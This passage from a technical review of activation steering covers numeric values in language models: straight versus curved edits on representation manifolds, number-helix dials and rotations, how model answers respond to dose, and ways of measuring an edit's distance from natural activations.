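| Chord | $t(\mu_b - \mu_a)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Along the curve | $s(u_t) - s(u_0)$ | Yes | Yes |

If the centroids lie on a straight line with equal spacing, then $s(u) = c + uv$ for some constant vector $c$, and $s(u_0 + 18) - s(u_0) = 18v$ for any starting value $u_0$. All four edits can then add the same vector, so the simplest one works as well as the others.

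On a curve, the vector that adds 18 has to change direction with the starting number. On the half circle, the step from 10 to 28 is as long as the step from 42 to 60 but points 39 degrees away from it. The steps from 1 to 19 and from 132 to 150 point in nearly opposite directions, 158 degrees apart.

Some methods let the vector change direction without fitting a curve through centroids. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation (kernel PCA), makes the edit in the transformed space, and maps the result back. The direction and length of the vector added to the model then depend on the starting activation. Separate steering vectors for different clusters of activations also pointed in quite different directions from the single overall vector. Sarfati and colleagues similarly fitted a curve through their nine probe vectors, so that the direction they added depended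 on the mean they wanted.

### What the edit keeps and what it overwrites

An experimenter can edit an activation by adding a vector to it or by replacing it. The centroid swap adds a vector and produces $\mu_b + r$, which keeps everything in $r$, including the current word. Replacing the activation with the target's centroid, $\mu_b$, discards $r$.

Replacing only the part within a subspace is a compromise. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, write it as

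$$h' = h + P^{+}(\pi - Ph),$$

where $\pi$ is the new point in 64 coordinates and $P^{+}$ converts coordinates back into a full activation. (They write their vectors as rows, so the order of multiplication differs.) This keeps the part of $r$ outside the 64 directions and overwrites the part inside them. Since those directions come from PCA on all the age problems, they presumably also hold other things that vary between problems, such as Alice's age, and the edit replaces these with averages too.

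The effect of losing $r$ depends on the layer. At the last token after layer 28, the model has little left to do except produce the answer, so the loss may not matter much. In the early layers that Gurnee and colleagues edited, the activation at "called" still has to carry the word's identity to the rest of the model. The centroid for 60 can't do that because it is an average over many unrelated tokens.

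Keeping more of the activation isn't always better, though. The part outside the subspace comes from the original prompt, and if it carries traces of the old value, the edited activation represents two values at once. Overwriting the whole activation removes those traces, but also removes everything else from the original prompt that the activation carried.

This makes some comparisons between edits hard to interpret. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 coordinates when they followed the curve but all 4,096 entries when they followed the chord, so the two edits differ in more than their path. Oozeer and colleagues replaced only the 64 coordinates for both the curve and the chord, but replaced the full activation in their own method, which learns its path from the model's outputs. They warn that part of their method's advantage in reaching the target comes from replacing the full activation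 rather than from the path.

### What each procedure requires

| | Fixed direction | Centroid swap | Chord | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled activations | Two groups, or a sample across the range | Starting and target values | Starting and target values | Enough values to trace the curve |
| Must one know the present value? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, or estimate it from the nearest point |
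| Must one know the order of the values? | Only for a regression | No | No | Yes |
| What sets the size of the edit? | A dose, which needs calibrating | The two centroids | The fraction $t$ | The target coordinate |

The along-the-curve edit has the most requirements. Oozeer and colleagues point out that the experimenter must supply labels and an order, and decide in advance whether the curve is open or closed. In return, the size of the edit is in the units of the number itself. A chord's $t$ has a clear meaning only at the two ends, since $t = 0.5$ between 42 and 60 may not represent 51.

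An experimenter can also try the fixed-direction edit beyond the labeled range, for example to push an age to 120 using a $v$ computed from ages 10 to 100. The centroid methods have no target at 120, and the data don't determine how a fitted curve should continue past its last centroid.

All four procedures require the experimenter to choose which layers and tokens to edit, and practice varies widely. Heinzerling and Inui made these choices with a coarse search on one property and reused them for all the others. They edited five layers centered about 30% of the way through the model, and up to four tokens around the end of the name. One reason to edit several layers is that later parts of a model sometimes compensate for a change made at only one. But additions to the residual stream accumulate, so adding the same vector at five layers can produce up to five times the change of a single addition,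 unless each edit starts from the unedited activation.

### Straight lines and curves as shortest paths

Wurgaft and colleagues also describe the choice between a chord and a curve as a choice of how to measure distance. Imagine that moving through activation space has a cost, and that the cost per step can vary from place to place, as walking is slower through a bog than on a road. A metric $G$ sets the cost at each point, and the length of a path $\pi$ is

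$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^{\top}\, G(\pi(t))\, \dot\pi(t)}\; dt,$$

where $\dot\pi(t)$ is the path's velocity. The shortest path between two points is called a geodesic.

In the flat metric, $G$ is the identity matrix $I$ everywhere. All steps of equal size cost the same, so the shortest path is a straight line, and following it gives the chord edit. The density metric makes a step expensive where ordinary activations are rare:

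$$G_E(h) = \big(\alpha\, e^{-E(h)} + \beta\big)^{-1} I.$$

The energy $E(h)$ is low where activations are common, so $e^{-E(h)}$ is large on the curve and close to zero far from it. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the range of lengths the metric can assign to a given step (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the dose). A third option, the pullback metric, measures a step's length by how much the step changes the model's output.

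The density metric comes from Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), who used it in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* to find natural-looking paths between images. They chose the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that $G$ is about $I$ on the data and $1000\,I$ in empty regions. Length depends on the square root of $G$, so a step through an empty region is about 32 times as long as the same step on the data. Multiplying both constants by the same number rescales all lengths equally, so only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ affects which path is shortest.

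Going around the half circle is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as far as going straight across. Suppose $e^{-E}$ is 1 on the curve and 0 everywhere else. A step off the curve then counts as $\sqrt{1 + \alpha/\beta}$ times as long as the same step on it, so the curve is the shorter path when $\alpha/\beta$ is greater than about 1.5. Bethune and colleagues used a calibration that gives a ratio of 999, far above this threshold. The density actually falls off gradually, so the shortest path would run slightly inside the curve.

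Wurgaft and colleagues use this metric to explain their edit, but they ran the edit with the spline. The metric needs no labels or order, but it needs an estimate of how common each activation is. Bethune and colleagues note that such estimates often get worse in high dimensions, where the data are sparse. The spline doesn't have to be the shortest route. In Goodfire's demonstration with weekdays, the path from Monday to Friday runs through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, although going back through Sunday and Saturday would take one step fewer.

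## Where does a straight edit take the activation?

The distance between a straight edit and the curve depends on how much the curve bends over the length of the edit. We can calculate this distance exactly for a circle.

### Leaving a circle

Suppose two values lie on a circle of radius $R$, an angle $\theta$ apart as seen from the center. The midpoint of the chord between them lies inside the circle by

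$$R\left(1-\cos\frac{\theta}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint of a straight edit lies about 5% of the radius $R$ inside the circle for a 36° change and 29% for a 90° change. For a 180° change, the distance is all of $R$ because the midpoint is the center, which is equally far from every value on the circle.

A chord also passes through the intermediate values at an uneven pace. If the two ends are 144° apart, the first quarter of the chord turns the activation's direction by only 15°, rather than the 36° of an even pace, and the middle half turns it by 114°. If they are 180° apart, the direction stays the same until the center and then reverses.

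Adding a fixed vector tangent to the circle at the starting value moves the activation outside the circle. A step of length $L$ ends $\sqrt{R^2+L^2}$ from the center. For $L=R$, the activation ends $0.41R$ outside the circle and turns 45° around the center, while moving the same distance along the circle would turn it 57°. Short steps end much closer to the circle, because the error grows with the square of the length. A step of $0.1R$ ends only 0.5% outside. Ten such steps, each at right angles to the line from the center to the current point, end 5% outside after turning 56°.

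*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses short steps of this kind to remove a concept such as gender from activations. At every step it estimates the local directions of the manifold from the nearest natural activations, so the edit can change direction along the way, which a fixed vector can't do. It also limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbors, because the flat approximation holds only over short distances.

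Patching can also leave the manifold, even when both activations come from real runs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) combine the first coordinate of $(R,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,R)$ to get $(R,R)$, which is again $1.41R$ from the center. They prove that patching separate coordinates will eventually leave a manifold of any shape except a box lined up with the coordinates.

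On the half circle of counts from 1 to 150, the chord between two counts can stay close to the curve, while the same vector added at another count can land far from it. The chord from 42 to 60 spans only 22°, so its midpoint is 1.8% of the radius inside the circle, which is less than the gap between neighboring counts. Adding the same vector to the centroid for 132, to reach 150, moves the activation almost straight outward. The new point is 37% of the radius outside the circle, in the direction of about 130. If later layers read the count from the direction, an edit meant to add 18 has lowered it by about 2. The best linear probe uses only the position along the diameter, so it would show a rise from 132 to 151.

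### Two edits on the number helix

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to written numbers has a straight number line and four dials, so an edit can be right on one part and wrong on another. In GPT-J they found that the parts are mostly perpendicular to each other, except for the number line and the sine of the $T=100$ dial, so it is reasonable to calculate each part separately. The two examples below set the radius of every dial to 1 and are calculations from their formula, not experimental results.

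The point halfway between the centroids for 30 and 40 is at 35 on the number line. The $T=100$ dial also points to 35, but from 5% inside its circle, because 30 and 40 are 36° apart there. On the $T=10$ dial, 30 and 40 have the same position, and so does every point on the chord between them. That dial therefore points to a last digit of 0, and the $T=2$ dial points to "even", although 35 ends in 5 and is odd. The $T=5$ dial is right because 30, 35 and 40 are all multiples of 5. Each part of this activation looks almost normal on its own, but no number has this combination of parts.

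Second, take the vector that changes 37 into exactly 40, and add it at 52 to get 55. On the $T=10$ dial, 37 is at 252° and 40 is at 0°, so the vector is

$$(1,\,0)-(-0.31,\,-0.95)=(1.31,\,0.95).$$

The number 52 is at 72°, which is the point $(0.31,\,0.95)$. Adding the vector gives $(1.62,\,1.90)$, a point 2.5 from the center at an angle of about 50°. Each digit takes up 36°, so this angle corresponds to a last digit of about 1.4, nearest to 1 instead of 5. The other parts of the helix fare differently:

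| Part | Correct position for 55 | Position after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Number line | 55 | 55 |
| $T=100$ dial | 198°, radius 1 | 193°, radius 1.15 (about 54) |
| $T=10$ dial | 180°, radius 1 | 50°, radius 2.5 (last digit near 1) |
| $T=5$ dial | 0°, radius 1 | 0°, radius 1 |
| $T=2$ dial | −1 (odd) | +3 (even, at three times the usual size) |

The $T=5$ dial is right only because 37 and 52 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. For the $T=10$ dial to be right as well, the starting number has to end in 7, like 37.

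Averaging the vectors that add 3 from many starting numbers would not fix this. On the $T=10$ dial, the vectors for the ten last digits point in ten evenly spaced directions, so they cancel out. They also cancel on the $T=5$ and $T=2$ dials. The averaged vector would move 52 to 55 on the number line but leave its last digit at 2.

Adding 10 is easier because the three short-period dials don't have to move. The $T=100$ dial is still a problem. Adding the vector from 30 to 40 to the activation for 80 moves its position on the number line to 90 but turns this dial back to about 73, because 80 is opposite 30 on the dial.

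These examples assume that the model reads a dial's value from its angle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested this for weekdays, which lie on a circle in Mistral 7B. They placed the activation at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, recorded the model's top answer at each point, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. Digits may work differently, but the result shows that a model can give orderly answers at points off the circle.

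### Turning the dials instead

Although no single vector adds 3 from every starting number, a single rotation of each dial does. To add $k$, we turn a dial of period $T$ by $\varphi = 360^\circ \times k/T$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi(a+k)}{T}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi(a+k)}{T}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\end{pmatrix}.$$

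The matrix depends on $k$ but not on the starting number $a$. To add 3, we turn the $T=10$ dial by 108°, the $T=5$ dial by 216° and the $T=100$ dial by 10.8°, and we change the sign of the $T=2$ dial. We then shift the number line by 3. If we start from 52, the $T=10$ dial goes from 72° to 180°, the position for a last digit of 5.

The vector that this rotation adds has the same length for every starting number $a$, but its direction rotates as $a$ changes. The vector is the same for every $a$ only if it is zero, which happens when the dial makes a whole number of turns. All four dials make whole turns only when $k$ is a multiple of 100, which takes the number outside the helix's range.

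A rotation combined with a translation shares the main convenience of the fixed vector, which is that the experimenter doesn't need to know the current value. It also handles noise better than a centroid swap. If an activation is slightly ahead of its centroid on a dial, rotation keeps it slightly ahead at the new position, whereas a swap leaves the deviation pointing in its old direction. However, the experimenter must first find the plane and center of each dial.

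Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, came close to testing this in Llama 3 8B. They fitted a separate circle for each digit position. Rotating a digit's circle by 180° should add 5 to that digit and drop any carry, so rotating the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They prompted the model with "x+0=" for every number x from 0 to 999 and rotated one digit at a time at layer 3.

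After the rotation, the model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In 47–50% of cases, it missed by less than one step of the edited digit. A linear edit aimed at the same target was exact in under 1% of cases, and replacing the number at random would be exact in 0.1%. Levy and Geva suggest that the rotation usually failed because the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may have moved some of the information elsewhere before layer 3.

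### What the later layers do with the new point

An edited activation can be far from any natural one and still work normally. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and the edit has moved it off the manifold by a vector $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$, then $\delta$ doesn't change the layer's output. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless, and extend the idea to any change that leaves the model's behavior the same. A layer that uses only the number line would give the same output for the edited 52 as for a natural 55.

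Some later layers do use the periodic features for exact arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that use these features to compute the sum of two numbers. They had to use a scaling factor of 10 to steer the answer through the features, and they suggest that the features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. An edit amplified that much will often push the features well outside their normal range.

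Normalization then rescales the activation to a standard length. If the activation consisted only of a circle centered on the origin, this would return any point except the center to the circle. It would correct the radius but not the angle, so the count of 132 that ended up near 130 would stay there. In a real activation, a dial is only one part, so normalization corrects even the radius only partly. Suppose the $T=10$ dial accounts for 10% of an activation's squared length. Making the dial 2.5 times as long raises the total squared length by 52%, so normalization multiplies everything by 0.81. The dial is still about twice its usual size, and the rest of the activation, including the parts that represent the current word and the topic, has shrunk by 19%.

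Rotations avoid this problem because they don't change the activation's length. *Angular Steering* (2025) uses them to change behaviors instead of numbers, rotating the activation within one plane by a fixed angle or to a target angle.

The nonlinear parts of the model are harder to predict. For example, a neuron might stay at zero unless the activation extends more than 1.2 in the direction of last digit 1 on the $T=10$ dial. Ordinary numbers reach at most 1, so the neuron never fires on them, and training on them doesn't determine what it should do when it fires. The edited 52 reaches 2.4 in that direction, so the neuron fires. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates unused pathways like this one. The model may then give a strange answer, or it may give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, which would mislead the experimenter.

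Some departures from the curve occur naturally, though. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) studied the ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how much a small change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity stretched inward and outward from each day like spokes. When the prompt made the day less certain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves"), activations moved inward along a spoke. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the center than when the prompt left no doubt about the day.

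The midpoint of a chord from Monday to Wednesday would be on the line from the ring's center to Tuesday, 38% of the radius inside the ring. If the model treats that point like the activations from the uncertain prompts, the edit will produce an uncertain Tuesday rather than something meaningless. Sarfati and colleagues saw something similar with a numeric estimate, where a straight edit toward a mean of 500 made the model's predictions too spread out.

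### Measuring the distance from the manifold

The simplest measure is the distance from the edited activation to the nearest point on the fitted curve. This distance gives most weight to the largest parts of the representation, which may not be the most important. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that dials with shorter periods are generally smaller. A wrong last digit may therefore add little to the distance, even though it makes the answer to a sum wrong. For the point halfway between 30 and 40, the relative sizes of the parts also determine whether the nearest number is 35 or one of the endpoints, 30 and 40.

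The distance also includes ordinary variation unrelated to the edit. In web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, measured in the plane of the ring. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together, and removing the shared shift reduced it to 0.23. The midpoint of a chord between neighboring days is only 0.10 radii inside the ring, so we can learn little about a single activation from a distance that small.

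An activation on the curve can be unnatural too. Gupta and colleagues found that activations clustered around the seven days and left the arcs between them mostly empty. Stating the time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighboring days were 44–60° apart. A spline through the seven centroids is smooth between days because the fitting method makes it so. Days of the week are discrete, so this may apply less to finely graded quantities such as a character count.

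We can avoid fitting a curve by measuring the distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural ones. *Curveball Steering* does this on artificial data, using patches of spheres in 512 dimensions. Straight edits landed farther from their nearest neighbors as the spheres became more curved, and at high curvature they were about three times as far away as the method's curved edits. For real activations, the result depends on having sampled enough similar text. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions, as Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Distribution Steering*.

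Vogels and colleagues reduce the activations with PCA and use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average relative to the spread in each direction. They choose the largest dose that keeps the activation within the 95th percentile of distances for the target behavior. This works when the activations fill an ellipse but not when they form a ring. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, every point on the circle has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41 and the empty center has a distance of 0, so the midpoint of a chord would count as more typical than either end.

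*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that output quality declines with distance along the steering line from the nearest point on the manifold. This describes the decline along one line but doesn't specify the manifold's shape or where it lies away from that line.

A more flexible approach is to learn the distribution of activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from web text. The model turns random noise into realistic activations by removing the noise in small steps. To repair an edited activation, they add some noise to it and use the model to remove the noise, which moves the activation back toward the natural ones. This made steered text more fluent at the same steering strength.

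The repair loses some information even when the activation was not edited, and the language model then predicts text slightly less well. The diffusion model also handles one token at a time and isn't given a separate copy of the original activation. A repaired activation can be realistic but represent the wrong number. If an edited activation is halfway between those for 30 and 40, the diffusion model could move it to the activation for 30, 35 or 40. Luo and colleagues suggest using the diffusion model's loss to flag unusual activations, but they leave that for future work.

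All of these methods evaluate one activation at a time. Grant and colleagues instead compare the whole set of edited activations with the natural set, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. Three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference between averages, produced larger distances than a comparison of the natural set with itself. But this distance describes an intervention's edits as a group, so it can't identify which individual edits went wrong.

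Even an accurate distance may not identify the harmful edits. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could respond to edited activations. Switching them off revealed which successful edits had depended on them. The models chose between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she", so the results may not fully apply to numbers.

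They scored each distance by how often it ranked an edit that worked through a hidden pathway above one that worked normally, where guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the nearest neighbors and distance from the local plane through them scored 0.21–0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. By these two measures, the pronoun edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked normally. The Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the setting.

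Liu and Chen had more success with the later layers. They forced each neuron back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. The point halfway between 30 and 40 poses the same difficulty because each of its values is within or near its normal range and only the combination is wrong.

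## How does the model's answer change as the edit grows?

In March 2024, Heinzerling and Inui made an early systematic measurement of how a model's numeric answers change with the size of the edit, using the partial least squares directions described above. They edited facts that Llama 2 had memorized, such as birth years, populations and elevations, and tested each property on 100 people or places that they had not used to find the directions. They asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born? One word answer only", added one direction in 80 different amounts, and recorded the answer each time.

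### Birth years and populations

The table shows some of the 13B model's answers about Popper after edits along the first birth-year direction. The largest dose tested was 1, and negative doses should make the year earlier.

| Dose | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1815 | 1888 | 1619 | 1882 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1932 | 1941 | 1941 |

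The answers mostly move in the intended direction, but very unevenly. A dose of 0.2 doesn't change the answer, 0.3 adds 27 years, and from 0.7 onward the answer stays at 1941. With negative doses, the answer falls to 1619 at −0.4, then rises to 1888 at −0.8. The largest positive dose adds 39 years, and the largest negative dose subtracts 87.

Other directions gave different sequences. The second raised the model's answer for Popper's birth year as far as 1955 but never lowered it below 1902. The fifth had the most orderly effect, although the first correlates most closely with birth year.

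Answers about population changed far more abruptly. The unedited model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. A dose of 0.1 along the main population direction raised this to 10 million, 0.2 raised it to 1.3 billion, and 0.5 or more raised it to 7.5 billion. The largest negative dose lowered the answer only to 12,000, a factor of 3.3, while a positive dose of the same size raised it by a factor of 187,500.

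### What a rank correlation leaves out

Heinzerling and Inui scored each series with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the answers matches the order of the doses. It is 1 if every increase in dose raises the answer and −1 if every increase lowers it. In the 13B model, the correlation averaged 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. These scores are good evidence that the directions affect the answers and usually shift them the right way.

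These rank correlations are much weaker evidence that an experimenter can choose the size of the change, because ranks ignore the size of each step. For five increasing doses, the unevenly spaced answers 1619, 1887, 1902, 1929 and 1941 would score 1, and so would the evenly spaced answers 1882, 1892, 1902, 1912 and 1922. The Zittau series scores 0.98.

Plateaus don't lower the correlation much either. If the answer were 1902 for the lower half of the doses and 1955 for the upper half, the correlation would be 0.87, higher than the average for birth years. Popper's series has a correlation of 0.91 even though the answer returns from 1619 to 1888. To judge calibration, we would need to compare the intended change with the actual change, but the experiment didn't specify an intended change in years for any dose.

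A high rank correlation doesn't show that the activations lie on a straight line, either. Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if the difference between any two activations is a multiple of one fixed vector, with the multiples in the same order as the values. That definition requires a straight line, but their experiment tests only the order of the answers. If the activations lie on a circle, for example, adding larger multiples of a tangent vector turns the activation further in the same direction. If the model's answer increases with the angle, it keeps rising and the correlation is 1.

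How well a regression could predict a property from activations was also a poor guide to how well the edit worked. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to predict in Heinzerling and Inui's regressions, with an $R^2$ of 0.43 against at least 0.79 for the others, but its response to editing was among the most orderly. Longitude was easy to predict but hard to edit. They suggest that the model encodes longitude and population less well than the other properties, which doesn't fit these regression results.

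They also measured side effects by editing one property and asking about another. In the 13B model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property they meant to edit and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the two figures were 0.65 and 0.53. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low scores for population and longitude. If it covers all nine properties in this test, the four with no individual score in the text would have to average about 0.96.)

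Some side effects are reasonable, since people born later usually die later. Birth-year edits changed death years with a correlation of 0.68. But the small gap in the 7B model suggests that its directions mostly represent large versus small numbers in general, which the model turns into a year or a population depending on the question. Heinzerling and Inui offer this as a plausible explanation. They also say that editing along a single direction is probably too simple, since their regressions needed several directions to predict most properties well.

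Later work has measured how the answer changes with the size of the edit in other tasks, such as counting objects, and has added equations for the shape of the response. Most of the equations come from experiments on personality traits and other non-numeric concepts, but they help explain why a numeric response might be uneven.

### What curvature predicts

If the values lie on a circle of radius $R$ and we add a tangent vector of length $L$, the activation turns by $\arctan(L/R)$. Lengths of $0.5R$, $R$, $2R$ and $4R$ turn it by 27°, 45°, 63° and 76°, so doubling the length less than doubles the angle, and the angle never exceeds 90°. If we instead move the activation along a chord between two distant points on the circle, the angle changes slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle. Curvature can therefore produce either a response that levels off or an S-shaped one.

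Other mechanisms produce the same shapes, so a single dose curve can't show that curvature is the cause. A better test is to add the same vector at several starting values and compare the effects with the fitted representation curve's predictions. On the half circle of counts, for example, the vector that raises a count of 42 by 18 should slightly lower a count of 132. If curvature is the cause, an edit that follows the representation curve should also remove the unevenness.

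Before making any edit, an experimenter can look for signs that a steering vector may be unreliable. Braun studied steering vectors for traits, each an average of the differences between many pairs of activations, and found that they worked more reliably when these differences pointed in similar directions. For numbers, we could check whether the step from the centroid for 10 to the centroid for 28 points in a similar direction to the step from 42 to 60, since both add 18.

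### Log-odds and probabilities

A function called softmax turns a model's logits, its scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and one has probability $p$, the difference between their scores is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that each unit of dose adds a constant amount to the log-odds:

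$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{\delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the dose, $b$ is the model's initial leaning, and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers in the style of, for example, a narcissist, then asked whether it would make various statements. They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to the model's behavior. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

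Equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 98.2% to only 99.8%. The probability therefore follows an S-curve as the dose grows. If a model's answer is either 42 or 60, its average answer follows the same S-curve, even if the centroids lie on a straight line.

To test for this effect, we can plot the log-odds against the dose. Softmax is enough to explain the S-curve if the plot is straight, but a bend means something else is involved, possibly curvature. In the trait experiments, the plot was straight for doses between −3 and 3 for some traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. At much larger doses, the probability returned to about 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples of one answer.

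With many possible numbers, softmax can also produce plateaus and jumps. Suppose the edit adds $\alpha c n$ to the score of each number $n$, where $\alpha$ is the dose and $c$ is a constant. The new probabilities are proportional to $p_0(n)\,e^{\alpha c n}$, where $p_0(n)$ is the original probability, and the average answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,(\text{mean})}{d\alpha} = c \times \text{variance}.$$

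If the model is almost certain of 1902, the variance is close to zero and the average barely moves. Once another year becomes nearly as likely, the variance is large and the average changes quickly. If the probabilities start as a bell curve, the edit shifts the curve without changing its width, and the average rises at a constant rate. An edit that widens the bell curve, like the one Sarfati and colleagues tested, must therefore change the scores in some other way.

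In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyze a simplified model in which every token's score changes linearly with the size of the edit. They prove that as the edit grows, nearly every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, while only the tokens that the direction favors most keep getting more likely. They found the same pattern in experiments that steered language models toward concepts such as joy and evil. If the edit changes a number, the answer 50 could therefore become likely and then unlikely again as the edit grows, even without any curvature.

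Normalization provably makes the response level off eventually. At a very large dose, the added vector is so much longer than the original activation that the output depends only on the vector, whatever the prompt. This happens whether the centroids lie on a line or a curve, so leveling off at extreme doses doesn't help us tell which.

### Plateaus and compensation by later layers

Small changes to a trained model's activations often have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) tested this by moving in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's, just after the first layer. The output barely changed within a stable region but changed sharply at its boundary, and a path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Untrained models had no stable regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and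 after more training. A numeric edit that crossed a few boundaries would produce flat stretches and jumps like those seen for Popper's birth year.

Curvature is a poor explanation for a flat stretch that begins at a dose of zero. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so a small step in a fixed direction should work almost as well as it would on a straight line, unless that direction is at right angles to the curve. If the flat stretch also appears when we move along the curve, the cause is probably a plateau in the model's response rather than curvature.

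*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that models are more sensitive in some directions than others, and that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement. Repeating an edit at a later layer should therefore shorten the plateau. The result is easier to interpret if the representation curve has a similar shape at both layers.

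Later layers can also partly undo a larger edit. To detect this, we can train a probe at each layer to estimate the number, then compare the estimates across layers after the edit. If later layers are undoing the edit, the estimates start near the intended value and drift back toward the original. If curvature is the problem, the activation is off the curve immediately after the edit. A linear probe may miss this, so we should also measure the activation's distance from the curve.

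Heinzerling and Inui found that editing five neighboring layers worked best. That fits the compensation account, but the improvement could also come from the larger total edit.

### Common numbers and separate digits

Some of the jumps could also occur because certain numbers are common in the training text. Heinzerling and Inui point out that 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the world, so both figures probably appear there often. An edit that pushes the model toward "a very large population" may just make it output the best-known large populations.

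Llama 2 writes a number one digit at a time, which makes some small changes harder than others. To change 1902 to a year in the 1800s, the edit has to make 8 more likely than 9 as the second digit. The model then completes the year with whatever digits are most likely after "18", which need not be 99. The edit can also change the notation. In the Zittau example, the answer switched from digits to the word "million", so the next possible answers were all far larger.

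We can test this explanation by editing the populations of many towns and checking whether the model's answers jump to the same few figures. We can also change the form of the answer, for instance by asking whether Popper was born after 1920. If the jumps come from the digits, they should move or disappear when the model answers yes or no, whereas an activation that has left the curve stays off it however the model answers.

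### Loss of competence

When the edit is large, the model may stop giving sensible answers of any kind. *Why Steering Works* separates this failure from the intended effect by comparing two matched answers to the same prompt, one that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than something else.

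Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a large edit reduces them to 3% and 1%. The first is still three times as likely as the second, so preference hasn't changed. But utility has fallen from −0.4 to −3.2 because the model now nearly always produces something else, a change we would miss if we looked only at the ratio.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference changed linearly at small doses, then leveled off. Utility was highest near a dose of zero and fell in both directions before leveling off. *Why Steering Works* attributes this decline to activations leaving the manifold, and its equations fit most of the curves with an $R^2$ above 0.95. But the preference equation has nine adjustable constants, and the distance from the manifold is set by those constants rather than measured, so a good fit to a smooth curve is only weak evidence for the explanation.

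Utility could also decline without a manifold. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with no manifold, prediction error still grows with the square of the dose when the dose is small. This happens because a fully trained model already makes the best predictions it can, so any shift makes its predictions on ordinary text worse on average. The researchers found the same U-shaped error curve in real language models.

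For numeric edits, a similar check is to add up the probabilities of all numbers in a plausible range. If the total stays high but the model gives the wrong number, the model can still do the task in general, and the error more likely comes from curvature or separate digits. If the total drops sharply, we can compare the result with an edit of similar size that stays on the curve. If that edit causes the same drop, leaving the curve is probably not the reason.

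### Mean, mode and spread

An average answer can also make an edit look much smoother than it is. Suppose an experimenter wants to move a count from 42 to 60 in three equal steps. Model A moves all its probability to 48, then 54, then 60. Model B predicts only 42 or 60, and each step moves a third of its probability from 42 to 60. In the table, the mode is the most likely answer and the spread is the standard deviation.

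| Fraction of the edit | Mean, A and B | Mode, A | Mode, B | Spread, A | Spread, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
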